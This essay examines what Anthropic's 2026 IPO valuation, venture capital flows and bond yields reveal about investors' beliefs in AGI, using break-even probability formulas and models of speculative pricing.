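On 10 November, Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share. The top of the range would have valued it at about $1.02 trillion, slightly more than its $965 billion valuation when it raised money in May, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In the same amendment, the company disclosed that it had met its research threshold, so investors' reaction to that news is hard to separate from their reaction to the price.

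Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to increase the offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million and to charge $83 per share, above the price range. At that price, The Tech Portal values the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares it may still have to issue, for example to employees. The offering was the largest initial public offering on record. Buyers have little say over how fast Anthropic develops AI, because its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes and a trust elects most of the directors.

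OpenAI has not published a prospectus. By September, it had lawyers preparing for a listing. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named two firms working on it that month and raised the question of how they would word the risk of extinction. Altman has since ruled out a listing in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" while people are so worried about AI safety, according to KJZZ. AP's *Anthropic shares open for trading at $111.50* reports that OpenAI doesn't plan to go public until next year. It could submit a confidential draft long before then, as Anthropic did.

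## How likely must AGI be for an investment in an AI company to make sense?

Investors who bought Anthropic's shares at $83 valued the company at more than $1 trillion. For the purchase to make sense, they must believe that the chance of AGI is at least the break-even probability, which is the lowest chance at which an investment earns the return its buyer requires.

Suppose an investor buys shares in an AI company when its valuation is V0, requires a yearly return of r, and sells after T years. To give her that return, the company must be worth V0(1 + r)^T when she sells. She thinks it will be worth VA if AGI has arrived by then and VN if it hasn't. If p is the chance of AGI, the average value she expects is

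p × VA + (1 − p) × VN

Setting this equal to the value she needs and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = (V0(1 + r)^T − VN) / (VA − VN)

The top line is how far the company would fall short without AGI, and the bottom line is how much value AGI would add.

In an invented example, an AI company is worth $1 trillion today, and AGI would make it worth $10 trillion. An investor who requires a return of 15% a year for five years needs the company to reach $2.01 trillion (1.15^5 ≈ 2.01).

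| Value without AGI | Calculation ($ trillion) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | (2.01 − 0.5) / (10 − 0.5) | 16% |
| $1.5 trillion | (2.01 − 1.5) / (10 − 1.5) | 6% |
| More than $2.01 trillion | No shortfall | No chance of AGI needed |

A valuation alone doesn't reveal what an investor believes about AGI. Three investors could pay the same price even if the first needs a 16% chance of AGI to justify it, the second needs a 6% chance, and the third needs none. The third might think AGI is impossible, while a fourth might be certain that it will arrive within five years and consider the price a bargain. At most, a valuation sets a minimum for the buyer's probability, and an observer can calculate that minimum only by knowing what the buyer expects without AGI and what return they require. If the buyer required a 25% annual return instead of 15%, the 6% in the table would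 become 18%.

### What Anthropic might be worth without AGI

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, estimated Anthropic's value two days after it published its prospectus. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026), he values the company at $1.475 trillion on what he sees as its most likely path. That estimate assumes revenue of $1 trillion in 2036 and an operating margin of 27.5%, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation*. His best case is $4.04 trillion. His worst is minus $373 billion, which means the company would not survive and its shareholders would lose everything.

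He later lowered his main estimate to about $1.35 trillion, or $77 a share, because of rising computing costs and tighter regulation, as Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share* reports. Buyers in the offering paid $83 a share, which values the company at about $1.46 trillion. If Anthropic is worth $1.35 trillion today without AGI and the best-case estimate with it, a 4% chance of AGI would justify the extra $6 a share. If Anthropic would be worthless without AGI, the chance would have to be 36%.

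But Damodaran's main estimate isn't really a value without AGI, because he expects the most powerful models to displace highly paid office workers and create a market of at least $5 trillion. Some people would call such models AGI. Ludovic Phalippou, who has written a book on valuing private companies, doubts that anyone can make such estimates. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), he argues that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics and that nobody knows what the AI industry will look like in five years. He gives his own valuation of under $1 billion, with no financial model behind it. If he is right about the inputs, any break-even probability for Anthropic is also a guess.

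### Dilution, competition and governments

The invented example assumes that the investor keeps the same share of the company, that the company keeps the gains from AGI, and that governments let it do so. The next table relaxes these assumptions, starting from the case where the company is worth $1.5 trillion without AGI.

| Change | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| New shares reduce the investor's stake by a quarter | 14% |
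| A government takes half the company's value if AGI arrives | 15% |
| Competition reduces the value with AGI to $3 trillion | 34% |
| Both the new shares and the competition | 79% |

A company dilutes its existing shareholders when it issues new shares to raise money or pay staff. Dilution could realistically reduce their stakes by a quarter, since shares that Anthropic may still have to issue make up more than a quarter of its $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price.

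Competition could weaken the case for investing even more. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, the blogger abundanist says many lab heads and investors wrongly expect the first lab with AGI to capture roughly the whole value of white-collar work, about $30 trillion a year worldwide. In its prospectus, SpaceX estimates its potential market at $28.5 trillion, with about 80% of that in business applications. The world spends only $5–6 trillion on information technology and software, so abundanist infers that SpaceX is counting on replacing wages.

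A lab can charge close to a worker's wage only if customers can't get the same work more cheaply elsewhere. Damodaran expects operating margins of about 40% on premium AI models and about 10% on mass-market ones, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At a 40% margin, a lab with $1 trillion of revenue would make an operating profit of $400 billion. If AGI tripled its revenue but competition from several rivals with AGI cut its margin to 10%, it would make $300 billion. The lab's shareholders could therefore do worse with AGI than without it, even if society gained enormously.

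Governments could tax the profits heavily, restrict what a lab may sell, or take control of the lab. These risks are hard to quantify, but they are larger if AGI arrives, because governments have much less reason to intervene in an ordinary software company.

### Why venture funds accept low odds

Venture investors often bet on outcomes that probably won't happen. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) examined American start-ups that received their first early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, but these produced about half of gross returns. Kerr and colleagues had to estimate many of the companies' final values, but the pattern held under a wide range of assumptions.

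Venture investors have often described a good portfolio as one in which a third of the investments fail, a third return the money invested and a third do well. Levine (2014), in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, cites research by the venture firm Correlation Ventures to argue that this rule is too optimistic. IMD's *Three key steps for CFOs in the AI era* reports that 65% of venture deals return less than the amount invested.

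Even experienced investors can't easily identify the winners. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one successful venture firm gave companies when they first invested. These scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with eventual returns, and companies that later did extremely well had scores statistically indistinguishable from those of the failures. The firm made most of its money on investments that its partners hadn't recognised as special.

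The formula shows why an investment can make sense even if success is unlikely. If a fund wants to triple its money on average, and a company will be worth either 50 times its present value or nothing, the fund needs only a 6% chance of success (3/50). Andreessen Horowitz's *Performance Data and the Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital* compares venture investors, who accept many losses for a few huge wins, to the baseball player Babe Ruth.

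Some venture investors do well without relying on rare, very large returns. In Fortune's *For startups, there's more than just hits and misses* (2010), Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures writes that he built an excellent record over 15 years with only one 100-fold return at his firm, on an investment led by a partner. He did it by keeping failures to less than a third of his deals and making a decent return on the middle third.

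A small chance of a huge success also stops justifying an investment once a company is already very valuable. An early investor in an AI lab could hope for 50 times her money, but a 50-fold rise from Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion would make the company worth about $48 trillion, roughly one and a half times annual US output. Late investors therefore need either better odds of a big success or a company that is worth a lot without one.

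### Paying in stages

A venture fund can also accept lower odds of success if it pays in stages. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. It returns $100 on average, so it isn't worth funding all at once. But if a test has a 10% chance of a good result, and the project would then have a 10% chance of success, the investor can wait for a good result before spending the $110. The overall chance of success is still 1%, but after a good result the project is worth $890 on average after costs (10% of $10,000, minus $110). The test is therefore worth paying for if it costs less than $89 (10% of $890).

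With a $20 test, the project would be worth trying even if the overall chance of success were only about 0.22%, compared with 1.1% without the test. The investor can therefore think success is one-fifth as likely and still put in some money, so a small first investment is very weak evidence of belief in the project.

The approach suits some technologies better than others. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, found that cheaper experiments led investors to give a little money to more start-ups, many of which they would probably abandon. The share of innovation in complex technologies fell, because early experiments there cost more and reveal less. According to Kerr and colleagues, venture investors put a lot of money into solar power and biofuels, but mostly withdrew after learning that these technologies had to be proven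 at large scale.

AI labs fall somewhere in between. Each new model tests whether more computing power still brings improvement, and customers quickly show what they will pay for it. But these tests have become very expensive, and a good result doesn't show how far away AGI still is. A shareholder can decline to buy more shares, but the lab is still bound by contracts such as Anthropic's long-term commitments to pay for computing capacity.

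Staged investment also depends on other people being willing to pay for the next stage. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model (*Financing Risk and Innovation*, 2014), investors back less innovative companies when they fear that later funding will be scarce. Giving a company more money at the start would protect it, but investors would then lose much of the benefit of being able to stop funding it. When money is plentiful, the same investors should be willing to back more experimental companies, even if their opinion of the technology hasn't changed. More money for AI labs might therefore mean only that investors expect funding to continue.

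### A ten-year fund and AGI in 2050

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. A venture fund that has to return its investors' money by 2036 can profit from AGI in 2050 only by selling its stake early to someone who values that prospect.

Suppose everyone agrees that an AI company will be worth $10 trillion when AGI arrives in 2050 and will earn nothing until then. Buyers who require a 15% annual return would pay $349 billion for it in 2026 and $1.41 trillion in 2036. A fund that bought in 2026 and sold in 2036 would earn 15% a year, even though AGI would still be 14 years away when it sold.

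The fund's return depends on what buyers believe in 2036. If they expect AGI in 2060, they will pay $349 billion, and the fund will have made nothing in ten years. If they expect it in 2040, they will pay $5.7 trillion. An investor can therefore lose money despite being right about AGI, or make a large profit despite being wrong. The break-even formula partly obscures this, because the company's value without AGI includes whatever the next buyer will pay in the hope that AGI will arrive.

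Funds have recently found many such buyers on the stock market. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and Anthropic's offering in November was even larger. But nearly all of the money from Anthropic's offering went to the company, so its early investors have to sell later at whatever price they can get. Asianet Newsable reports that the shares fell nearly 9% on one Friday soon after the listing.

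Most venture funds may want AGI to arrive late. In *Why Most VCs Need AGI to Be Late*, Wolfe argues that a typical fund owns software companies that a general AI agent could replace, so it needs to sell them before AGI arrives. On this view, only a minority of funds are betting on AGI itself, and their limited partners have accepted the risk. Wolfe offers no data on what funds own, and mentions a counter-argument from David Frankel of the venture firm Founder Collective, who thinks people would take a decade to adopt AGI. But venture capital does include many investments that AGI could ruin.

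### Reasons to invest without believing in AGI

Anthropic's present business is reason enough for some buyers to invest. The arguments for and against investing on that basis don't require a view on AGI. Financial Express reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. More than 1,900 customers had each spent at least $1 million over 12 months. According to WLRN, Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, an early investor, called the listing one of the best ways to invest in AI applications and said his firm had reduced its investments in chips and data centres. But Damodaran notes that the top five customers provide a quarter of the revenue and that growth slowed in the third quarter.

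Another reason to invest is the fear of missing the best company. Kerr and colleagues recount that Sequoia invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999 for a stake worth over $4 billion by the time it sold in 2005. David Cowan of Bessemer Ventures had reportedly asked how he could leave a friend's house without going near the garage where Google's founders were working. Sequoia risked losing $12.5 million, but Bessemer missed a far larger gain by refusing to invest. An investor who remembers this might buy shares in every leading AI lab while doubting that any particular one will succeed.

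Fees can make venture partners less careful about the odds. A firm that charges 2% a year on a $1 billion fund will collect $200 million over ten years even if every investment fails. A stake in a famous AI lab may also help the firm raise its next fund, long before anyone knows whether the investment was good. Partners still have a reason to care about results, because most of their potential earnings come from a share of the profits, but they don't share the losses in the same way.

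Large technology companies also invest because they fear falling behind one another. Buntz (2026), in *The gunslinger's dilemma*, describes their plans to spend about $700 billion in 2026 as an arms race, which continues even though Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun warn that the current approach may be reaching its limits. A company with a profitable search engine or office software could lose customers to a rival's better assistant, whether or not the assistant leads to AGI. The companies might all prefer to spend less, but each has reason to keep spending while the others do.

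### Does the spending say anything about AGI?

Sarma and colleagues call the investment of large technology companies a "market weight signal". The case for taking it seriously is that these companies have "skin in the game", since one that builds too many data centres loses billions, far more than a commentator loses by predicting AGI too early. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the few forecasting inputs with genuine predictive value, partly because its scale is unprecedented. Their comparison with Cyc, the 1980s knowledge base, is rather unfair, because Cyc was a single project, while much of a large technology company's spending pays for ordinary cloud computing and warehouses.

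Sarma and colleagues' objection that the biggest spenders often make the boldest claims doesn't affect the break-even probability. Their objections about rivalry and a lack of alternatives do:

- Rivalry. Suppose a large company could buy the AI lab in the original example, and that a rival's AGI would otherwise destroy $3 trillion of its own value. Its break-even probability would fall from 6% to about 4%, because buying the lab would now also prevent a loss.
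- Few alternatives. A company with more cash than good ideas may accept a low return. If it required only 5% a year, the lab would need to be worth just $1.28 trillion after five years. As it would be worth $1.5 trillion without AGI, the company could invest without giving AGI any chance at all.

With these numbers, a lack of alternatives weakens the signal more than rivalry does, but this would not hold for a company that feared losing much more than $3 trillion.

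In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) try to infer from this spending how much the AI sector's productivity has risen. They estimate that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle will invest $1.09 trillion in 2027, up from $155 billion in 2022. They assume that companies maximise their value and that the last dollar each one spends just earns its required return. When AI becomes more productive, more equipment is worth owning, so spending jumps while companies acquire it. On these assumptions, the sevenfold rise in spending implies that the sector's productivity has risen by a factor of about 2.7. If rivalry or a lack of alternatives explains some of the spending, the true factor could be lower.

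A 2.7-fold rise would add a total of about five percentage points to economic growth by 2030. This is far more than some economists expect from AI, but much less than most people would expect from AGI. Wachter and Wachter also describe a "singularity" scenario, in which further jumps of the same size make growth much faster. They give each jump a 50% chance per year over a two-year window. They chose that figure to represent extreme uncertainty and fit the range of industry forecasts, and did not derive it from the companies' spending.

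## Whose beliefs do the investment flows express?

American companies raised $515.8 billion of venture capital in the first nine months of 2026, about 44% more than in all of 2021, the previous record year. AI companies received 82.7% of the 2026 total. Both figures come from the National Venture Capital Association, which compiles them with the data company PitchBook (NVCA, 2026). Because they measure dollars, they don't show how many investors are optimistic about AI or expect AGI.

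### Totals for 2025 and 2026

Data companies differ slightly in what they count as venture capital. For the same nine months, Crunchbase counted $679 billion worldwide, according to The National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026). The accounting firm KPMG counted $728.3 billion, according to newmoney's Greek report *KPMG* (2026), and CB Insights counted $698.3 billion, according to Kommersant's Russian report *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). CB Insights defines venture capital broadly enough to include $2.2 billion for Liverpool Football Club.

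The table combines CB Insights' worldwide figures with NVCA's American ones. The 2025 figures are from CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) and the yearbook that NVCA (2026) published in April.

| | Total, 2025 | AI's share | Total, January to September 2026 | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | $469 billion | 48% | $698 billion | 71% |
| United States | $320 billion | 65% | $516 billion | 83% |

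OpenAI and Anthropic account for much of the increase. Kommersant reports that OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion, together about a third of the world total. Without them, AI's worldwide share in 2026 would have been 57%.

The size of the typical deal has barely changed. CB Insights' average deal size more than doubled, from $23 million in 2025 to $49.8 million in 2026, but its median rose only from $3 million to $3.4 million, and the number of deals fell by 18%. In the first half of 2026, AI companies received 86% of American venture money but accounted for only 43% of deals, according to the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), so most deals were in companies that PitchBook doesn't classify as AI.

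### Who led the largest rounds

In the first quarter of 2026, five American companies raised $195.6 billion, PitchBook and NVCA reported that spring. In the second quarter, seven rounds of at least $1 billion raised a combined $87.2 billion. These 12 rounds accounted for about 69% of American venture investment in the half-year, and more than 9,000 other rounds made up the rest. Rounds of less than $100 million accounted for 12.5% of the money, down from 43.8% in 2024.

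The two biggest rounds of the half-year were OpenAI's, at $122 billion, and Anthropic's, at $65 billion. Anthropic (2026) names Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital as lead investors. Verdict also lists six co-leads, including GIC, which invests for the government of Singapore. SoftBank led OpenAI's round jointly with Andreessen Horowitz, D. E. Shaw Ventures, MGX, TPG and accounts advised by T. Rowe Price, according to Converge Digest. Together, these 16 organisations led or co-led rounds worth 45% of the half-year's total.

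The investor that leads a round mostly negotiates its terms, and others may supply more of the money. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon agreed to put $50 billion into OpenAI, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. Microsoft, the venture firms and other investors account for the remaining $12 billion, about a tenth of the round. The $122 billion total includes the $35 billion that Amazon will pay only if certain conditions are met.

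Anthropic's round had more ordinary investors, but cloud companies had already committed $15 billion of it. Amazon supplied $5 billion of this, according to The Decoder's *Claude company Anthropic nears a trillion-dollar valuation after raising $65 billion* (2026). Amazon therefore owns shares in both labs, and D. E. Shaw Ventures also joined both rounds. An investor with stakes in both doesn't need an opinion about which lab has the better approach.

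Many venture investors own shares in neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. PitchBook and NVCA expect a large portion of them to receive nothing from the listings of these two companies and SpaceX. Some may think AGI is far away, but others would have bought shares if they could. A $50 million fund can't put much into a $65 billion round, and the lab chooses whose money to take. A fund's lack of shares in a lab is therefore poor evidence of what its partners believe about AGI.

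GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* (2026) describes the present as an "era of consensus deals", in which funds with money to spend crowd into the same few companies. This is a consensus about which companies to own. In the PitchBook and NVCA report, Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan attributes part of the concentration to industry-wide agreement about AI's wholesale impact. Investors could agree on both points and still disagree about whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2080.

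### Separating venture funds from other investors

The usual statistics make it hard to tell how much of the money comes from venture funds, because they count the full value of every round that other investors joined, even if venture funds supplied most of it. According to NVCA, hedge funds, sovereign funds, corporations and other "nontraditional" investors took part in about 30% of American deals in 2025, and those deals made up 83% of the total value. NVCA conservatively estimates that these investors themselves contributed $80 billion to $100 billion or more, which is 25–31% of the $320 billion total.

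For the first half of 2026, the same method gives $330.1 billion for rounds that included a corporate investor and $325.1 billion for rounds that included a crossover investor (a fund that buys both private and public shares). Together these far exceed the $412.7 billion that all American companies raised, because many rounds appear in both figures.

American venture funds raised $108.5 billion from their limited partners in the first nine months of 2026, according to NVCA, equal to 21% of the $515.8 billion that companies raised from investors of all kinds. The funds' share of investment could be higher, because they also spend money raised in earlier years, but they probably did not supply most of the total.

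A few firms control much of this money too. Funds of at least $500 million made up 6% of the funds that closed but took in 78.1% of the money. CB Insights' *State of Venture Q1'26* (2026) counted 9,999 active investors worldwide in the first quarter, the fewest since 2020.

Large technology companies' spending on their own data centres and equipment is not venture capital. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% on the previous year, according to a count published by Tom's Hardware. The four companies' boards of directors approved this spending, which is more than all American companies raised from venture investors in nine months.

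Adding the $725 billion to the venture total could count some money twice, so the sum shouldn't be treated as the amount bet on AI. If Amazon invests in OpenAI, OpenAI can spend the money on Amazon's computing services, and Amazon can spend the proceeds on data centres. The same dollar would then appear as both venture investment and capital spending. Kyle Stanford (2025), an analyst at PitchBook, describes this as a "somewhat circular economy" in *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market*. He also thinks the four largest deals of 2025 probably didn't take money away from other start-ups, because much of the money came from technology companies that would not otherwise have funded those start-ups.

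### How optimists can set the price

Even if every dollar came from someone with a considered view of AGI, the price of an AI company wouldn't reflect the average view. The economist Edward Miller explained why in his 1977 paper *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion*. He considered a market in which people disagree about what a share is worth and can't sell short (sell borrowed shares to profit if the price falls). Pessimists can only stay away, so the most optimistic people end up owning all the shares.

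The price depends on the marginal investor, the least optimistic person whose money is still needed to sell all the shares. At a higher price, this person would drop out and some shares would go unsold, while at a lower price, investors would want more shares than are available. People who are more pessimistic than the marginal investor don't affect the price, whether they think the company is slightly overvalued or worthless.

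Private companies fit Miller's assumptions well, because investors normally can't borrow their shares. Newcomer recalls that the audience at the 2025 Cerebral Valley AI Summit voted the AI search company Perplexity the one they would most like to short. Perplexity was private, so the vote had no effect on its valuation. A year later, its head, Aravind Srinivas, said at the same conference that the critics had been wrong.

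The break-even formula can be turned round to show how large the effect might be. With the same symbols as before, an investor who thinks the chance of AGI is p will pay up to

V0 = (VN + p(VA − VN)) / (1 + r)^T

Suppose again that an AI company will be worth $10 trillion in five years with AGI and $0.5 trillion without it, and that everyone requires a return of 15% a year. Investors' estimates of the chance of AGI are spread evenly from 0 to 40%, and the most optimistic tenth have enough money to buy all the shares. Their estimates run from 36% to 40%, so the marginal investor's estimate is 36%. The price is (0.5 + 0.36 × 9.5) / 2.01, or about $1.95 trillion. At the average estimate of 20%, the price would be only $1.19 trillion.

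Nine in ten investors gave AGI less than a 36% chance, but an outsider who took the price for the average opinion would conclude that the average was 36%. How far the price is from the average depends on how many investors it takes to buy the whole company.

| Share of investors needed | Marginal investor's estimate | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.6% | $2.12 trillion |
| 10% | 36% | $1.95 trillion |
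| 50% | 20% | $1.19 trillion |
| 75% | 10% | $0.72 trillion |

When a company is small, a few enthusiasts can buy all of it. As it grows, it has to persuade less convinced investors, unless the enthusiasts are extremely rich. This is one reason the valuations of the largest labs could be closer to average opinion than those of small start-ups.

Disagreement alone can also raise the price. If estimates ran from 10% to 30%, the average would still be 20%, but the marginal investor in the most optimistic tenth would estimate 28%, and the price would be $1.57 trillion. A valuation could rise from $1.57 trillion to $1.95 trillion without any good news about AI if investors' opinions moved further apart.

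Reported valuations may be even higher than this argument implies. PitchBook and NVCA point out that the valuation announced after a round is usually the highest in that round, and that some investors pay less. The marginal investor may therefore have paid less than the headline price.

The marginal investor may also have a reason to buy that has nothing to do with AGI. Ali Ghodsi, the head of the software company Databricks, said in November 2026 that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had been quick to support AI companies whenever investors hesitated, according to Newcomer. Suppose a chip maker buys new shares in the example at the $1.95 trillion valuation, the lab spends all the money on the chip maker's chips, and 60% of that is profit. If the lab would not otherwise have bought those chips, the chip maker's net cost is only 40% of what it paid for the shares. It would break even if the chance of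 AGI were 11%, while other investors paying the same price would need a 36% chance.

### Buying shares in order to resell them

In Miller's market, the price never exceeds what the most optimistic investor thinks the company is worth. In 1978, Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* that the price can exceed this limit, because a buyer will pay extra for the chance to sell later to someone who has become more optimistic.

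Suppose two groups of investors are each rich enough to buy the whole company, and both give AGI a 20% chance today. Both groups think next year's models are equally likely to be impressive or disappointing. The first group would raise its estimate to 35% if they were impressive and lower it to 5% if they were disappointing. The second group thinks benchmark scores reveal little about AGI, and would stay at 20% either way.

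If the models are impressive, the first group will own the company and the price will reflect a 35% chance. If they are disappointing, the second group will own it and the price will reflect 20%. Anyone who buys today can expect to sell at a price that reflects 27.5% on average, so the company is worth $1.55 trillion now. Yet nobody thinks the chance of AGI is above 20%, and everyone would pay only $1.19 trillion if they had to keep the shares until the end. Buyers pay the remaining $350 billion or so for the chance to resell.

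This matters for venture funds, which eventually have to sell. A partner who buys at a price that implies a 27.5% chance of AGI isn't necessarily more optimistic than a researcher who says 20%. She may expect someone else's opinion to change. She also doesn't have to think the next buyer will be foolish, because each group believes it interprets the evidence correctly.

### What happens when doubters can trade

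Neither model accounts for investors learning from one another. If nine in ten people refuse to pay what an investor is offering, she has reason to wonder whether they know something she doesn't. If everyone in Miller's example moved their estimate halfway towards the average of 20%, the estimates would range from 10% to 30% and the price would fall to $1.57 trillion.

Investors could also push the price up by learning from one another. They rarely see each other's estimates, but they do see purchases, which only optimists make. A partner who treats every large round as good news about AI, and never hears from the people who declined to invest, will become too optimistic. Stanford thinks there is probably an AI bubble, and that envy and fear of missing out drive much of the investment. Nisha Dua of BBG Ventures says in the PitchBook and NVCA report that limited partners are chasing areas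 that are already attracting capital, though they are also thinking about how to diversify.

Shareholders in private companies who have lost confidence can sell to other investors in secondary sales, which came to more than $100 billion in 2025, according to NVCA. These sales weaken the objection that money gets stuck in private companies, but they don't do much to make prices reflect the average opinion. Someone who never owned the shares still can't bet against them. Doubters who sell need more optimistic buyers, so secondary sales can even bring the market closer to Miller's model.

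Doubters can also keep a private company from raising more money, but its official valuation may not change. PitchBook and NVCA found at the end of 2025 that 41% of American unicorns, private companies valued at $1 billion or more, had not raised money since at least 2022. Totals based on companies' last known valuations still include the prices that optimists paid several years ago.

Once a company lists on a stock exchange, pessimists can sell its shares short, so the price should tend to fall if private investors had been too optimistic. Cerebras, an AI chipmaker that presents itself as a competitor to Nvidia, is a good example. It listed in 2026 at a valuation of $34.3 billion. Its shares opened at $385, more than double the offer price, but had fallen below the offer price by the time PitchBook and NVCA wrote their mid-year report.

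This is what Miller's argument predicts, but it is weak evidence about AGI. Cerebras sells chips, so its shares could fall because of competition from Nvidia. The pattern is also older than the present boom, since only three of the ten largest American technology listings before Cerebras and SpaceX rose in their first year.

SpaceX and Anthropic are so far counterexamples to the view that private investors were much too optimistic, because public investors paid more than they had. SpaceX listed at $1.7 trillion and rose above $2 trillion in early trading. Anthropic's offering in November valued the company above its private round in May. But Anthropic's revenue grew between the two dates, so buyers had new reasons to pay more.

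Miller's assumptions may also hold for a while after a company lists. Anthropic sold only about 7% of the company in its offering, and early holders can't yet sell most of the rest. That leaves fewer shares for short sellers to borrow, and a small group of enthusiasts can buy all the shares for sale. The price will be a better measure of investors' opinions once the limits on sales have lapsed.

Even then, Miller's argument wouldn't prove that the optimists are wrong. If the most optimistic investors are also the best informed, a price that reflects only their views could be more accurate than the average opinion, though it still wouldn't show that most investors agreed with them.

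### Do investors back only one technical approach?

Investors have also funded people who think that scaling existing methods won't be enough, though the sums are much smaller. Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kommersant. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs announced in March that it had raised about $1 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. The two rounds total about $6 billion, compared with the $227 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic raised in nine months.

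The ratio partly reflects what each approach costs to test, so it is less alarming than it would be if it reflected only investors' beliefs. Suppose a thorough test of scaling costs $100 billion and one of a new idea costs $1 billion. An investor who thought each was equally likely to produce AGI might pay for both, and 99% of her money would go to scaling. The remaining $1 billion would still be a very large amount for a research group to receive before it has shown that its method works.

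In the third quarter alone, OpenAI raised $10 billion, only twice as much as Safe Superintelligence. A single quarter's figures depend heavily on when each company raises money, but investors were clearly willing to fund an alternative. They may have been backing Sutskever's record more than any particular theory of his.

Smaller labs are trying other routes. Asher Spector co-founded and runs Flapping Airplanes, a research lab that aims to make AI more efficient, particularly in training. According to Newcomer, he isn't worried that OpenAI and Anthropic will move into the same area, because his lab has different incentives and no existing business to protect. Nvidia has invested in both Flapping Airplanes and OpenAI. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, has started River AI to give businesses models that they can own and improve themselves. He is betting that many moderately capable models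 will be more useful and safer than a few extremely powerful ones, which is more a different view of the market than a different route to AGI.

Most AI start-ups aren't testing any theory of how to reach AGI. AI companies made up 46.5% of early-stage American deals in the first three quarters of 2025, and Stanford attributes this to specialised agents and products for particular industries, not to general models. A company that uses an existing model to process insurance claims needs the model to be good at that task. Its investors may prefer AGI to come late, as Wolfe argues most venture funds do.

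Even buying shares in OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't commit an investor to the view that scaling is enough to reach AGI. These labs employ many researchers and can adopt good ideas from elsewhere. An investor could agree with LeCun that language models alone won't reach AGI and still expect Anthropic to build whatever comes next, because it will have the computing power, customers and money when somebody works out how.

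## What do bond and share prices say about AGI?

A few enthusiasts can set the price of a private AI lab, because doubters have no shares to sell. Government bond prices reflect a much wider range of opinion than venture capital does. Pension funds, insurers, banks, foreign governments and ordinary savers hold trillions of dollars' worth of these bonds, and most of these holders never invest in a venture fund. Investors who think the price of a bond is wrong can also bet in either direction.

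In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek lists financial markets among four possible signs of approaching AGI, alongside research breakthroughs, new products and the use of AI at work. If AGI were approaching, he would expect investment in AI to surge, the shares of companies that benefit to rise steeply, and interest rates to go up. He also warns that markets are noisy and prone to booms and busts.

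### Why AGI should raise interest rates

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish developed the argument about real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. People save because they expect to want the money later. Someone who expects to be enormously rich in 20 years will have little use for an extra dollar then, and someone who expects everybody to be dead will have none, so both would rather spend it now. Expecting either rapid growth or catastrophe therefore reduces the reason to save, and borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract money.

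Some evidence supports the part about growth. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) reports that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared countries and found higher long-term real interest rates where people expected faster growth. Nobody can run a similar test for human extinction.

A simple model gives an idea of how large the effect should be. Suppose people have logarithmic utility, which means that someone who spends twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. They are also impatient, and value the future 1% less for each year they have to wait. The real rate *R* on a loan of *T* years then satisfies

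e^(−*RT*) = e^(−0.01*T*) × the average of (spending today / spending in year *T*)

The left side is today's price of a bond that pays $1 in year *T*. If spending grows by 2% a year and AGI is impossible, the 30-year real rate is 3.0%, which is the rate of impatience plus the growth rate.

Now suppose AGI might raise growth to 30% a year from year ten. If it does, people will spend about 490 times as much in year 30 as they do today, and the $1 from the bond will be almost worthless to them. A 20% chance of AGI therefore makes the bond worth about 20% less and raises its yield to about 3.7%. The last column of the table shows what happens if AGI raises growth only to 5%.

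| Chance of AGI from year ten | 30-year real rate if AGI brings 30% growth | 30-year real rate if AGI brings 5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 3.9% |

A 20% chance that AGI kills everyone by year 30 would also give a rate of about 3.7%, because the bond would then be worthless. A rise in rates therefore can't show whether investors have become more hopeful or more frightened about AGI.

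### What inflation-protected bonds pay

The US Treasury sells bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields directly measure real interest rates. In late 2025, the 30-year bonds yielded roughly 2.5%, below the real rate the model predicts even if AGI is impossible.

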